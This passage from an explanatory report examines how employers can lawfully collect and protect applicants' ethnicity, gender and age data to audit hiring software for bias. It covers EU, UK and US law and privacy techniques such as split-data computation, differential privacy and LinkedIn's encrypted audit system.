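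Another amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen notes that many already do, though the legal position is disputed. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the governments' version a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, because noyb expects companies' interests to prevail almost automatically. The June draft still required companies to weigh their interests against people's rights, and Rudl reports that people would keep a right to object.

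In recruitment, this change would matter more for gender and age than for ethnicity, because a provider that estimates ethnicity would still have to satisfy Article 9. A provider that estimates gender to look for bias would have a stronger case, since the June draft lists bias detection as an interest that can benefit the people concerned.

#### Access and breach reports

Of the Commission's proposed changes, a limit on people's requests for their own data may affect rejected applicants most. An employer could resist a request if the person was using it for something other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four earlier cases. In one, six Uber drivers had requested data about how the company's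 systems assigned and priced their work, and an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose much of it in 2023. The researchers concluded that workers would find it harder to get such results under the proposed rules.

The study tested the Commission's text, one of the stricter proposals in the debate. The governments' June draft requires the employer to show that the person intended to abuse the right, for example by making a request only to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether her profile contains an ethnicity label could rebut that accusation well, because checking whether an organisation uses data lawfully is a central purpose of the right.

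The Commission also proposed that companies report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and that they have 96 hours instead of 72. The EU's data protection authorities support a higher threshold and a longer deadline, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The duty to report a leak of names and CVs could then depend on whether the company recognised how much they reveal about ethnicity.

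### Deleting records and proving discrimination

Deleting applications promptly protects applicants from breaches and misuse, but it can destroy evidence of discrimination. Employers need the records to defend themselves, and rejected applicants need them to show how the employer treated other applicants.

A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer in her forties, without an interview. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin and asked to see the file of the person who got the job. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether discrimination seemed likely. An employer that has already deleted the file can't disclose it.

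Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim, and the claim can also serve as the Article 9 condition for keeping sensitive data. An applicant can ask an employer to keep her data but stop using it for anything else. This is useful when she discovers an inferred ethnicity label that a recruiter may have used to filter her out, because she would lose the best evidence of what happened if the employer deleted it.

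These rules don't justify keeping everything indefinitely. The ICO advises against retaining data in case it proves useful. Deadlines for legal claims are a better guide, but they vary widely. Applicants in Germany generally have two months to notify an employer of a discrimination claim, whereas US rules require private employers to keep application records for at least a year, and longer if someone files a charge. A multinational may therefore need different deletion dates for the same type of record.

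An employer can delete some data earlier than the rest. To recalculate the selection rates in the invented pool, it needs only the number of people who applied and the number selected in each group, and it can keep these four numbers after deleting every CV. But it can't tell from them whether a particular member of group B was better qualified than the people selected from group A, so it should keep the applications until the deadline for individual claims has passed.

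It should also keep separate counts for each job, because totals can hide a gap in one job, as in the earlier warehouse and finance example. But separate counts can create a privacy problem. If only one member of group B applied for a job, the entry "0 of 1 selected" reveals that applicant's ethnicity to any colleague who remembers who applied.

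## Laws that permit collection and restrict use in selection

Employers need to know applicants' groups to compare selection rates, but storing each applicant's ethnicity creates risks for those applicants. Many laws therefore allow employers to collect a characteristic for monitoring but restrict its use in deciding whom to hire. The most familiar example of this *separation of collection from use* is a monitoring form that recruiters never see.

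### The argument for separation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An employer can't measure indirect discrimination without knowing which groups its applicants belong to.
2. Applicants can supply this information themselves.
3. Regulators and courts can enforce a ban on using it to select individuals.
4. Employers should therefore collect the information and keep it away from the people and software that make the decision.

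Employers can look for some indirect discrimination without group data. National statistics show that women interrupt their careers more often than men, so requiring ten years' unbroken employment would probably exclude a larger share of women. But a screening system may combine hundreds of details, and no published statistics describe their combined effect. Name-swap experiments and inferred labels can help, but both can miss a real gap between groups.

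Applicants may decline to give the information, as many on USAJOBS did. Even if most answer, a very small group may provide too few answers for a reliable comparison. Self-reporting therefore works better for a company with thousands of applicants than for one that hires ten people a year.

Enforcement is difficult because applicants can't see whether a recruiter has looked at their monitoring forms. However, an employer can store the answers in a database that recruiters can't open and log everyone who does open it. An employer can't log what a recruiter infers from a name, so a ban on using stored answers is probably easier to enforce than a ban on discriminating by what a CV reveals. Storing the answers separately doesn't stop recruiters from drawing inferences from the CV.

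Some people also need an employer to take their characteristics into account. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives the example of software that sorts job applicants. If the software ignores disability, it may misinterpret details that a disability has affected, so including disability status can make the result fairer. The employer then needs a legal ground for using sensitive data in decisions about individuals, because the permission for monitoring doesn't cover such decisions. It would make sense to ask about disability twice, once on a confidential monitoring form and once when offering adjustments.

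Another objection, made by the EEOC's chair, is that an employer that sees a gap may discriminate to close it. The US Supreme Court considered a case of this kind in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Court ruled for the White and Hispanic firefighters who had sued, because the city had acted on race without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it fairly for every group. It is therefore much safer for an employer to use group totals to improve its next selection procedure than to change the results of people it has already assessed.

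The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the employer will act on what it finds. If the employer never looks at the results, applicants bear the risk of a data breach and get nothing in return.

### The EU's Article 4a

In 2024 the EU's AI Act created an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for bias testing, but only for *providers*, the companies that develop high-risk systems. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk. Most employers are *deployers*, which use a system that someone else developed, so the exception didn't cover them.

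The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and covers providers and deployers of any AI system. It includes deployers because, according to the regulation's introductory recitals, their actions can also cause bias. For example, an employer might use a fair scoring tool with a badly chosen pass mark.

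Employers don't need Article 4a to test for bias by gender or age, which aren't special category data.

#### What "strictly necessary" requires

Article 4a permits processing sensitive data only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For employers, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A screening system that disadvantages an ethnic group could easily meet this condition.

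An employer with a pool as large as the invented one has a good argument that strict necessity allows it to ask every applicant, because a small sample can fail to detect a gap between groups. Suppose the employer asks a random sample of its applicants and all of them answer. The 15-point gap between the groups would be statistically significant only about one time in five with a sample of 100, and slightly more than half the time with 300. With all 1,000 applicants, it would certainly be significant.

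#### The safeguards

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions as well as the GDPR's usual rules:

- *No adequate alternative*: other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- *Limits on reuse*: technical measures restrict what else anyone can do with the data, and the organisation uses up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
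- *Access control*: only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
- *No transfer*: no other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- *Deletion*: the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- *Records*: the organisation writes down why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

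A name-swap experiment uses invented CVs, which are synthetic data, so an employer has to explain why the experiment wouldn't be enough. It could say that the experiment can't measure selection rates among its real applicants. This is a convincing reason to collect data if the employer is checking for indirect discrimination, but a weaker one if it only wants to know whether its software reacts to names.

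The ban on transfers complicates audits because the employer deals with the applicants while the provider has the software. The employer could get every applicant's score from the provider and do its own comparison by ethnicity, but many employers don't have a statistician. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", so it is unclear whether an outside auditor could do the work. The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors, which handle data on the employer's instructions, so an auditor in that role might be allowed. Encrypted audits could also help.

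Deletion makes it harder to monitor a system over several years. An employer could still keep totals for each group, but if it later wanted to test a new version of the software on the same applicants, it would no longer have their answers.

#### No duty for employers to test

Article 4a states that it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. An employer that doesn't want to know whether its software disadvantages a group can ignore the new permission, although discrimination law still applies to the results.

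The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their development data for possible bias and take measures against it. For hiring software, this duty applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Products put on the market before that date are exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the European digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, warns that this gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. Frequent updates may limit the problem, because a significant design change ends the exemption.

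#### Whether Article 4a covers inferring ethnicity

Neither Article 4a nor the recitals mention inferred data. An employer could argue that the article covers inferred data anyway, since the GDPR defines "processing" as almost any operation on personal data, which would include estimating ethnicity from a name. The purpose also fits the article, because the employer would be looking for bias.

The main difficulty is showing that the inference is necessary, which an employer will struggle to do if it could ask applicants instead. Inaccurate guesses may also fail to detect the bias, and processing that can't achieve its purpose is hard to describe as necessary. Telling applicants that software will estimate their ethnicity, as the GDPR's transparency rules would normally require, might upset them more than an optional question would.

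An employer has a better case for inference if it has asked applicants and received too few answers, calculates only group totals and deletes the probabilities immediately, as LinkedIn does in the US. Even then, it would need evidence that the estimates were accurate for its own applicants. Article 4a therefore leaves some room for inference, but courts and regulators have not yet established how much.

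In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but can't be based on ethnic origin or race. The Council's commentary on the decision gave names and previous nationality as examples of objective data. A French employer may therefore find it easier to compare applicants by name than to ask about their ethnicity, whereas the British regulator prefers asking. It is unclear how this ruling fits with Article 4a, which applies directly in every EU country.

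#### Critics and supporters

EDRi fears that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It argues that pseudonymisation offers weak protection, because AI tools can increasingly re-identify people in detailed datasets. It also objects that providers of systems not classed as high-risk can use sensitive data without meeting most of the AI Act's other requirements, which makes misuse harder for regulators to detect.

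The objection to pseudonymisation is particularly relevant to hiring because an employer that replaces names with codes still has the CVs, and an unusual career could identify someone within seconds. Access control therefore matters more than the codes. The gap in oversight matters less in the long term because hiring systems are generally high-risk, but it will persist until the duties for those systems apply in December 2027.

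The EU's data protection authorities took a more favourable view in their assessment of the Commission's draft, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the wider exception in principle because undetected bias can harm everyone the system later assesses. But outside high-risk systems, they wanted to limit it to cases where the possible harm was serious enough to justify using sensitive data.

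The final text follows much of the authorities' advice. The Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and lawmakers restored "strictly necessary". The authorities also found the draft unclear on whether deployers had to test for bias, and lawmakers clarified that they don't. The authorities had asked for examples of harmful systems outside the high-risk category, and the recitals now include tools that assess applications for public permits. Their proposed "sufficiently serious" threshold didn't become a separate condition, although the list of relevant harms partly serves that purpose.

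The best argument for Article 4a is that employers already have the information needed to discriminate, because CVs contain names, languages and addresses. The earlier restrictions on sensitive data did more to prevent careful employers from checking for discriminatory results than to stop careless ones from producing them. This argument supports collecting applicants' answers under strict controls more than it supports assigning ethnicity labels to people who never supplied any.

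### The United Kingdom

#### Equality monitoring

The UK had a rule of this kind before the AI Act. Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows organisations to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation where necessary to check whether different groups receive equal opportunities or treatment. The permission doesn't cover processing "for the purposes of measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject", meaning the person the data is about. An employer can therefore use a monitoring form to discover that few Pakistani applicants reach the shortlist, but not to choose which applicants to interview.

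The processing must also not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and people can demand in writing that the organisation stop using their data for this purpose. An applicant can exercise that right only if she knows about the data, and she is much more likely to know if she completed a form than if software inferred her ethnicity.

The ICO confirms that employers can use this permission to test hiring software. In its example, an employer worries that a CV-scoring system disadvantages members of certain religions because employers historically excluded them from some professions. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs and compares the system's results for each group. In almost all such cases, the employer also needs a written policy explaining how it protects the data.

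Unlike Article 4a, the British permission doesn't require the employer to rule out synthetic data, and it doesn't prevent the employer from sharing answers with an outside auditor. The UK GDPR's general rules on necessity and security still apply. The British permission also gives people a specific right to opt out, which Article 4a doesn't.

The Act doesn't prohibit inferring ethnicity for monitoring either. But the ICO concluded in 2024 that inferred data is too inaccurate, which makes it hard to argue that inference is necessary. A UK government report, *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, is somewhat more favourable to methods that estimate the make-up of whole groups, because they might not require a label for each person. But it says that data protection law will probably still cover inferred characteristics, and that using proxies is sometimes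 entirely inappropriate.

#### The new rules on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave British employers another reason to keep ethnicity out of selection. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement only if it had the person's explicit consent, needed the decision for a contract or was authorised by law. According to the ICO, these restrictions now apply only if the decision is based at least partly on special category data, which includes ethnicity. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

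An employer can therefore reject applicants automatically based on their test scores, as long as it informs them and lets them contest the decision and ask for human intervention. If the software also uses their ethnicity, the stricter rules apply. Using gender or age doesn't trigger those rules, although discrimination law still restricts it.

Software can infer ethnicity without anyone intending it to. The ICO's general test for special category data depends on intention, but in its AI guidance it tells organisations that they need an Article 9 condition if a system infers such data, "whether unintentional or not". It accepts that they may not be able to tell from the inputs and outputs alone whether a system is doing this. An employer that has deleted names and ethnicity from its applications therefore can't assume that Article 9 doesn't apply.

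The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about the new rules between 31 March and 29 May 2026. It plans to withdraw the previous version when it finishes the new guidance. The new guidance will also contribute to a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

#### What employers told the regulator

Many of the employers that spoke to the ICO already collect demographic data without using it to make decisions. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that most of their recruitment tools had an optional demographic question at the end of the process, and that the employers used the answers to monitor for bias. Some had also limited what hiring managers could see, so that irrelevant details wouldn't influence them.

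This is encouraging, although these employers had volunteered to take part. Collecting answers doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyse them. In one case study, there was no evidence that the employer periodically checked its chat-based assessment for bias. The employer also didn't track how often recruiters offered jobs to people with a "red" score, although it could have done so with the scores and offers it already had, without any demographic data.

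The ICO expects employers to ask developers about bias testing and to run their own trials. Civil society groups and trade unions that spoke with the ICO also wanted monitoring of aggregated results to become standard practice.

### The United States

#### Asking and storing

US federal law doesn't generally prohibit employers from asking applicants about their race or sex, but asking can be risky because the EEOC assumes in its guidance that employers ask for information in order to use it. A question about race on the application itself can therefore become evidence of discrimination. An employer with a legitimate need for the information, such as tracking who applies, can ask on a separate form. The EEOC suggests a tear-off sheet, and the modern equivalent is a screen that recruiters can't open.

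The rules on age are similar. Asking for an applicant's date of birth isn't unlawful in itself, but the EEOC examines such requests closely because they may deter older people from applying.

The EEOC's regulations on annual workforce reports also recommend that employers keep any permanent record of employees' race separate from the files used for personnel decisions. The regulations allow "visual surveys", in which the employer records workers' race by looking at them, so official US employment figures may include inferred characteristics. The regulations don't require employers to measure how accurate these inferences are.

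Federal contractors used to have a stronger duty to record the race and sex of applicants where possible, under a 1965 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

#### The federal retreat

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. By the end of September, the EEOC was closing the remaining complaints that relied only on disparate impact, leaving the people who filed them to sue on their own. The 1978 guidelines behind the four-fifths rule are now under threat. They also include instructions for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and ethnic group, so withdrawing the guidelines completely would remove one of the main federal reasons to collect the data.

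These changes don't prevent applicants from suing, as Derek Mobley did over Workday's software. But a gap in selection rates is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation, and considering applicants' race to close the gap is more likely to lead to one. Some employers may decide that they are safer without the data. That could leave them unable to answer a private lawsuit, in which the applicants' own experts may estimate race from names.

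#### New York City's bias audits

In New York City, an employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to CIO Dive, the required comparisons include selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by age. An audit would therefore show if a tool favoured Black women but disadvantaged Black men.

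Audits normally use historical data from employers' real use of the tool. If there isn't enough, the auditor can use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The rule also requires the summary to state how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown, so readers can see whether the audit covered only a small share of applicants.

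The city's ban on inferred data appears to come from the department's guidance to employers rather than from the rule itself, which only distinguishes between historical and test data. The ban prevents auditors from using a name classifier to fill in missing demographic data, but it doesn't lead more applicants to provide that data.

The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must reach. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue the employer. Many employers seem not to publish anything. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The others may not all have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

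#### California

California's employment regulations require employers to collect data on applicants' race, sex and national origin for record-keeping. If employers collect it on a form, the form must be separate or detachable from the application. Employers can't base a decision on whether an applicant completed the form.

New rules on automated hiring have supplemented these since 1 October 2025. They confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to automated systems, including those that discriminate through proxies. They don't require bias testing, but a court considering a discrimination claim can take into account whether the employer tested for bias, how good the test was and how the employer responded to the results. Testing may therefore do little to help an employer that found a gap and ignored it.

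Employers must also keep application records and data from automated systems for four years, much longer than the federal minimum of one year.

#### Limits on asking for graduation dates

A few states restrict what age information employers can collect, instead of requiring them to keep it separate from the hiring decision. Since 2021, Connecticut has prohibited employers from asking for dates of birth, school attendance or graduation on an initial application, and Colorado has had a similar rule since July 2024. Both states make exceptions, such as for jobs with a legal age requirement. In Colorado, an employer can still request transcripts if it tells applicants they may remove the dates. Oregon introduced a similar ban in 2025 that generally applies until after the first interview.

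These laws stop application forms from requiring people to reveal their age. They have less effect on CVs, because applicants can still include their graduation dates and software can estimate their age from those dates. A 2001 graduate who leaves out the date may also reveal her approximate age by listing 25 years of experience.

Restricting questions about age also makes it harder to monitor applicants by age. An employer could ask for an age band on a separate voluntary form, but it would have to check whether its state counts that form as part of the application.

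### One employer under different laws

Suppose an employer has 1,000 CVs, and its screening system has selected 470 of the applicants. It has never asked about ethnicity and now wants to know whether the system disadvantages any ethnic group. Its options depend on where it recruits:

| Place | Must the employer test? | Can it ask applicants? | Can it infer ethnicity from the CVs? |
|---|---|---|---|
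| EU | No, but the provider will have duties from December 2027 | Usually, with strict safeguards; difficult in France | Unclear, and hard to justify if it could ask |
| UK | No specific duty, but the regulator expects checks | Yes, for monitoring only | Not expressly banned, but the regulator considers it too inaccurate |
| New York City | Yes, every year, if the law covers its system | Yes, on a separate form | Not for the compulsory audit |
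| California | No, but testing can help its defence | Yes, and it should already have done so | No specific ban |
| Rest of the US (federal law) | No | Yes, on a separate form | No general ban |

In most of these places, the best source of data is an optional question for future applicants. The employer could also write to the 1,000 people who have already applied, but those applicants know the outcome, which could affect who replies and hide the gap. Waiting for the next vacancy takes longer but gives more reliable results.

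In New York City, the employer may not have time to wait, because it can't use a covered system without a recent audit. The auditor could do little with the employer's own CVs without demographic answers, so the employer would probably need test data. In the rest of the US, the employer could estimate ethnicity with BISG today. The main risks would be a misleading result and an unlawful response to it, such as adding members of group B to the current shortlist because of their ethnicity.

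The employer can run a name-swap experiment immediately in any of these places, since invented applicants have no privacy to protect. If the system scored the same CV differently under another name, the employer would have good reason to stop using it without waiting to collect applicants' answers. Unchanged scores wouldn't rule out indirect discrimination.

A multinational could use almost the same monitoring form everywhere but would have to treat the answers differently. New York requires an independent auditor, which Article 4a may not allow because it prohibits access by other parties. California's four-year retention rule also conflicts with the EU's requirement to delete sensitive data once the employer has corrected the bias. The company would therefore need separate databases for European and American applicants, with different deletion dates and access permissions.

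## Technical ways to keep a characteristic out of the decision

An employer that asks applicants their ethnicity for monitoring has to hide the answers from whoever makes the selection. The selection could still depend on ethnicity in other ways, so the employer has to prevent that too.

Suppose the employer with the invented pool of 1,000 applicants locks their monitoring answers in a database that no recruiter can open. Its screening system has learned from past hiring decisions to give lower scores to CVs that list certain languages or societies. It still selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, because the CVs contain enough proxies for group membership. Locking the answers away does not prevent this gap, but the employer can use them to detect it.

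### Separate databases and outside auditors

The simplest way to hide monitoring answers from recruiters is *role-based access*, which ties permissions to people's jobs. Recruiters can open applications, and an equality analyst can open the monitoring answers. Both sets of records carry the same random reference numbers instead of names. To compare selection rates, the analyst matches the answers to a list of reference numbers marked "selected" or "rejected" and reports only the totals.

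This is cheap and probably enough for most employers, but a readable list of applicants' ethnicity still exists, and a careless administrator or an intruder could copy it. LinkedIn considered storing members' data in an encrypted table with strict access controls, but rejected the idea partly because staff would still have had to decrypt the table and analyse data about identifiable people (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*).

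An outside organisation can collect applicants' answers about gender, ethnicity and age instead of the employer, which keeps them out of recruiters' reach even if the employer's controls fail. But applicants then have to trust that organisation not to lose or misuse their data. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) note in *Blind Justice* that a company may also have to show the organisation its confidential model.

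### Counting group members with split data

*Secure multi-party computation* lets two or more parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other their own. A simple version splits each applicant's answer into two random-looking numbers, one for the employer and one for an auditor.

The example below uses arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101, so 102 becomes 1. Each applicant's code is 1 if they belong to group B and 0 otherwise. For each applicant, software gives the employer a random number from 0 to 100 and gives the auditor the number that makes the two add up to the code.

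| Applicant | Code | Employer's number | Auditor's number | Sum | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 65 | 102 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 11 | 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 90 | 102 | 1 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 103 | 2 |

The employer learns nothing about applicant 1 from the 37, because it doesn't see the auditor's number, which would be 65 if her code were 1 and 64 if it were 0. The auditor learns nothing from the 65 either, because the auditor's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 whichever code she has.

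The two parties exchange only their totals, 38 and 65. These add up to 103, or 2 modulo 101, so the pool contains two members of group B. The method works for larger pools if the modulus is greater than the number of applicants, and Kilbertus and colleagues use a modulus of 2⁶⁴.

The parties can count selected members in the same way. Suppose the employer selects applicants 1 and 2 and tells the auditor their reference numbers. The employer's numbers for these applicants add up to 127, or 26 modulo 101, and the auditor's add up to 76. The total is 102, or 1 modulo 101, so one of the two selected applicants belongs to group B. The group's selection rate is therefore one in two.

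This protection fails if the two parties pool their individual numbers, since anyone with both 37 and 65 can work out applicant 1's group.

### When totals reveal an individual

Even correct totals can reveal which group a person belongs to. Here the employer learns from the totals that two of the three applicants belong to group B, but only one of the two it selected does. Applicant 3, the only one it rejected, must therefore belong to group B.

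Anyone who can get totals for two sets of applicants that differ by one person can work out that person's group. For example, they could ask how many of all 1,000 applicants belong to group B, then ask the same about 999 of them. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both sets are large.

*Differential privacy* is the usual remedy. It adds random noise to the results so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's data affected them. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit on one person's influence. Adding or removing that person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.65 when ε = 0.5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

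A common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε to a simple count, or about 2.8 people when ε is 0.5. The table shows how much this noise affects selection rates if the group sizes are already public and the employer adds noise only to the number selected.

| Group | Selected | True selection rate | Typical error from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 800 | 50% | 0.4 points |
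| B | 70 of 200 | 35% | 1.4 points |
| B, if it were smaller | 7 of 20 | 35% | 14 points |

The noise barely affects the figures for the original pool, but for a group of 20 it could easily turn 35% into 21% or 49%. People in small groups, who have the most reason to worry about being identified, are therefore also the hardest to monitor.

The employer also has to limit how often it publishes results. If it released the same total 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the noise away.

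*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits with noisy totals, using US data on reoffending and health insurance. The audits were reliable with 1,000 people if ε was at least about 0.5, and with more than 5,000 people even at a much stricter ε of 0.05. These results are encouraging for large employers, but each racial group made up at least a fifth of the data. A vacancy with 50 applicants, or an ethnic group that makes up 2% of a pool, would be much harder to audit this way.

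An auditor also needs to know how much noise the results contain. Meta adds noise to the figures on who sees its adverts, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the company didn't tell its auditor the value of ε, which controls the amount of noise.

Developers can also add noise while training a model to make it harder to find out whose data they used. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found in experiments that models trained this way remained accurate for large groups but became far less accurate for small ones.

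### An early proposal

Kilbertus and colleagues were among the first to apply split data to fairness. In their design, each person's web browser splits the sensitive answer and sends one part to the company and the other to a regulator, so nobody else ever holds the whole answer. The two parties can then do three things together:

- *Certify a model*: they check whether its results meet a fairness standard, without the regulator seeing the model.
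- *Train a model*: they build one that meets the standard from the start.
- *Verify a decision*: if an applicant complains, they check that the company used the certified model and didn't secretly replace it with another.

Certification took less than a second on a laptop for each of five datasets, the largest with about 65,000 people. Training took between one minute and just under two hours. The calculations were practical even in 2018, at least for the simple models tested.

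The design assumes that the company and the regulator follow the procedure and don't collude. It also hides only the answer, so in a hiring version the employer would still have the applicant's name and CV and could often guess her ethnicity from them.

### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses a related method for its checks of ranking software, which combine BISG estimates of members' race with the answers of the few who have stated it. One party is the company's responsible AI team, which has the race estimates. The other is the product team that runs the software under test. Osoba and colleagues describe the main steps:

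1. The AI team encrypts its list of member IDs and race probabilities, then deletes the readable copy.
2. Both teams encrypt the IDs in both lists. The order of encryption doesn't matter, so the same member gets the same scrambled ID in each list.
3. The AI team matches the lists and deletes the scrambled IDs. It can now read the race probabilities again, but no longer knows whose they are.
4. It multiplies the product team's encrypted results by the probabilities and adds them up. The form of encryption allows this without decrypting the results.
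5. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

| Information | Responsible AI team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Member IDs | Readable only before step 1 is complete | Readable |
| Race probabilities | Readable, but without IDs after step 1 | Encrypted |
| Each member's scores and outcomes | Encrypted | Readable |
| Totals for each group | Encrypted | Readable |

LinkedIn also applies differential privacy to members' self-reported race. With ε = 4.5, it keeps 94.7% of the answers and randomly changes the rest to another category, so someone who compared several audits couldn't be certain of any member's answer. This is weak protection on its own, so the company also sets minimum population sizes and requires approval for each new measurement. Members can opt out.

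The published tests covered two systems, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them. Neither showed a statistically significant racial disadvantage. However, LinkedIn reports a difference only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, the gap must be about 1.4 times as large as a standard significance test requires, so the company could miss moderate differences. Encryption doesn't correct errors in the inferred race probabilities.

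Both teams work for LinkedIn, whereas Airbnb and Meta involve outside organisations. LinkedIn could also rerun BISG at any time, because it has its members' surnames and locations. The system mainly prevents the creation of a permanent list of members' estimated race, and stops employees from looking someone up by accident or out of curiosity. It can't protect members from a company that has decided to identify their race. It was also expensive to build, and testing the two-party software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable ordinary program.

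### A trial at a job portal

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system designed for hiring. An independent third party asks candidates for their characteristics after they learn the outcome, splits each answer between itself and the employer, and deletes the original. Candidates who decline get a dummy value, which the calculation filters out, so the employer can't tell who answered.

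The researchers tested the calculations at InfoJobs, a Spanish job portal, on 1.78 million applications to 8,429 job adverts. A data scientist spent roughly five months developing the process, which took about 46 minutes to run. But InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, and used only the age and gender that candidates had already given it. The trial therefore showed that the calculations work on a large scale, but did not test whether candidates would give their ethnicity to an outside organisation.

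The design could help an employer comply with Article 4a's ban on giving other parties access to sensitive data. However, the third party briefly sees each answer before splitting it. Splitting answers in the applicant's browser would avoid this. Asking applicants for the data after the decision also risks selective non-response, which encryption cannot correct.

In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about whether they would share data with systems of this kind. When asked directly what mattered, participants emphasised privacy protection and the type of information requested. When they chose between realistic scenarios, payment and the purpose of the monitoring mattered more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies. Surprisingly, requests for more data made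 them more willing to share, perhaps because they thought their answers would then be more useful. These choices were hypothetical, and people may be more cautious with a real employer.

### Training with group data and scoring without it

To make selection depend less on a characteristic, a developer has to change the screening system. One option is to use applicants' group membership to train the system but not to score new applicants.

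Training normally looks for the model that makes the fewest errors on past data. *Fairness-constrained training* also penalises differences between groups:

total penalty = error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the gap adds to a model's penalty. Suppose one model makes errors on 10% of past applicants and has a gap of 15 percentage points. Another gives less weight to unbroken employment, makes errors on 12% and has a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0.1, the first model has the lower penalty, 11.5 against 12.5. If λ is 0.5, the second does, 14.5 against 17.5. Either model can score a new applicant without knowing her group.

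Kilbertus and colleagues instead set a limit on the gap, and the training process increases λ for as long as the gap exceeds that limit. They measure the gap by the covariance between applicants' groups and their scores, because this is easier to calculate than the ratio in the four-fifths rule. A small covariance usually brings selection rates closer together but doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy the rule.

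Their models' accuracy stayed within four percentage points of a standard method that used unencrypted data. The method worked least well on a dataset on reoffending that had seven sensitive characteristics, one of them shared by only ten people in the training data. With strict limits, the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction. In hiring, this would mean rejecting everybody, which eliminates the gap by making both selection rates zero. A less extreme model could also narrow the gap by selecting fewer people from group A without selecting more from group B, so an employer needs to check both rates as well as their ratio.

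Whether a drop in measured accuracy means worse hiring depends on what the training data records. If the data records past hiring decisions and recruiters discriminated, a model that stops copying the discrimination will seem less accurate. If the data records how well people later did their jobs, lower accuracy is more likely to mean worse hiring, although those records can be biased too.

### Adversarial training

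*Adversarial training* uses two models. The first scores applicants, and the second, called the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the score. Training penalizes the first model when the adversary predicts well, which changes how the first model scores applicants. The adversary is then retrained on the new scores, and the process repeats until its predictions are no better than chance.

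In the invented pool, an adversary given only the selection outcomes would start with an AUC of 0.575. Reducing this to 0.5, the chance level, would require equal selection rates for the two groups.

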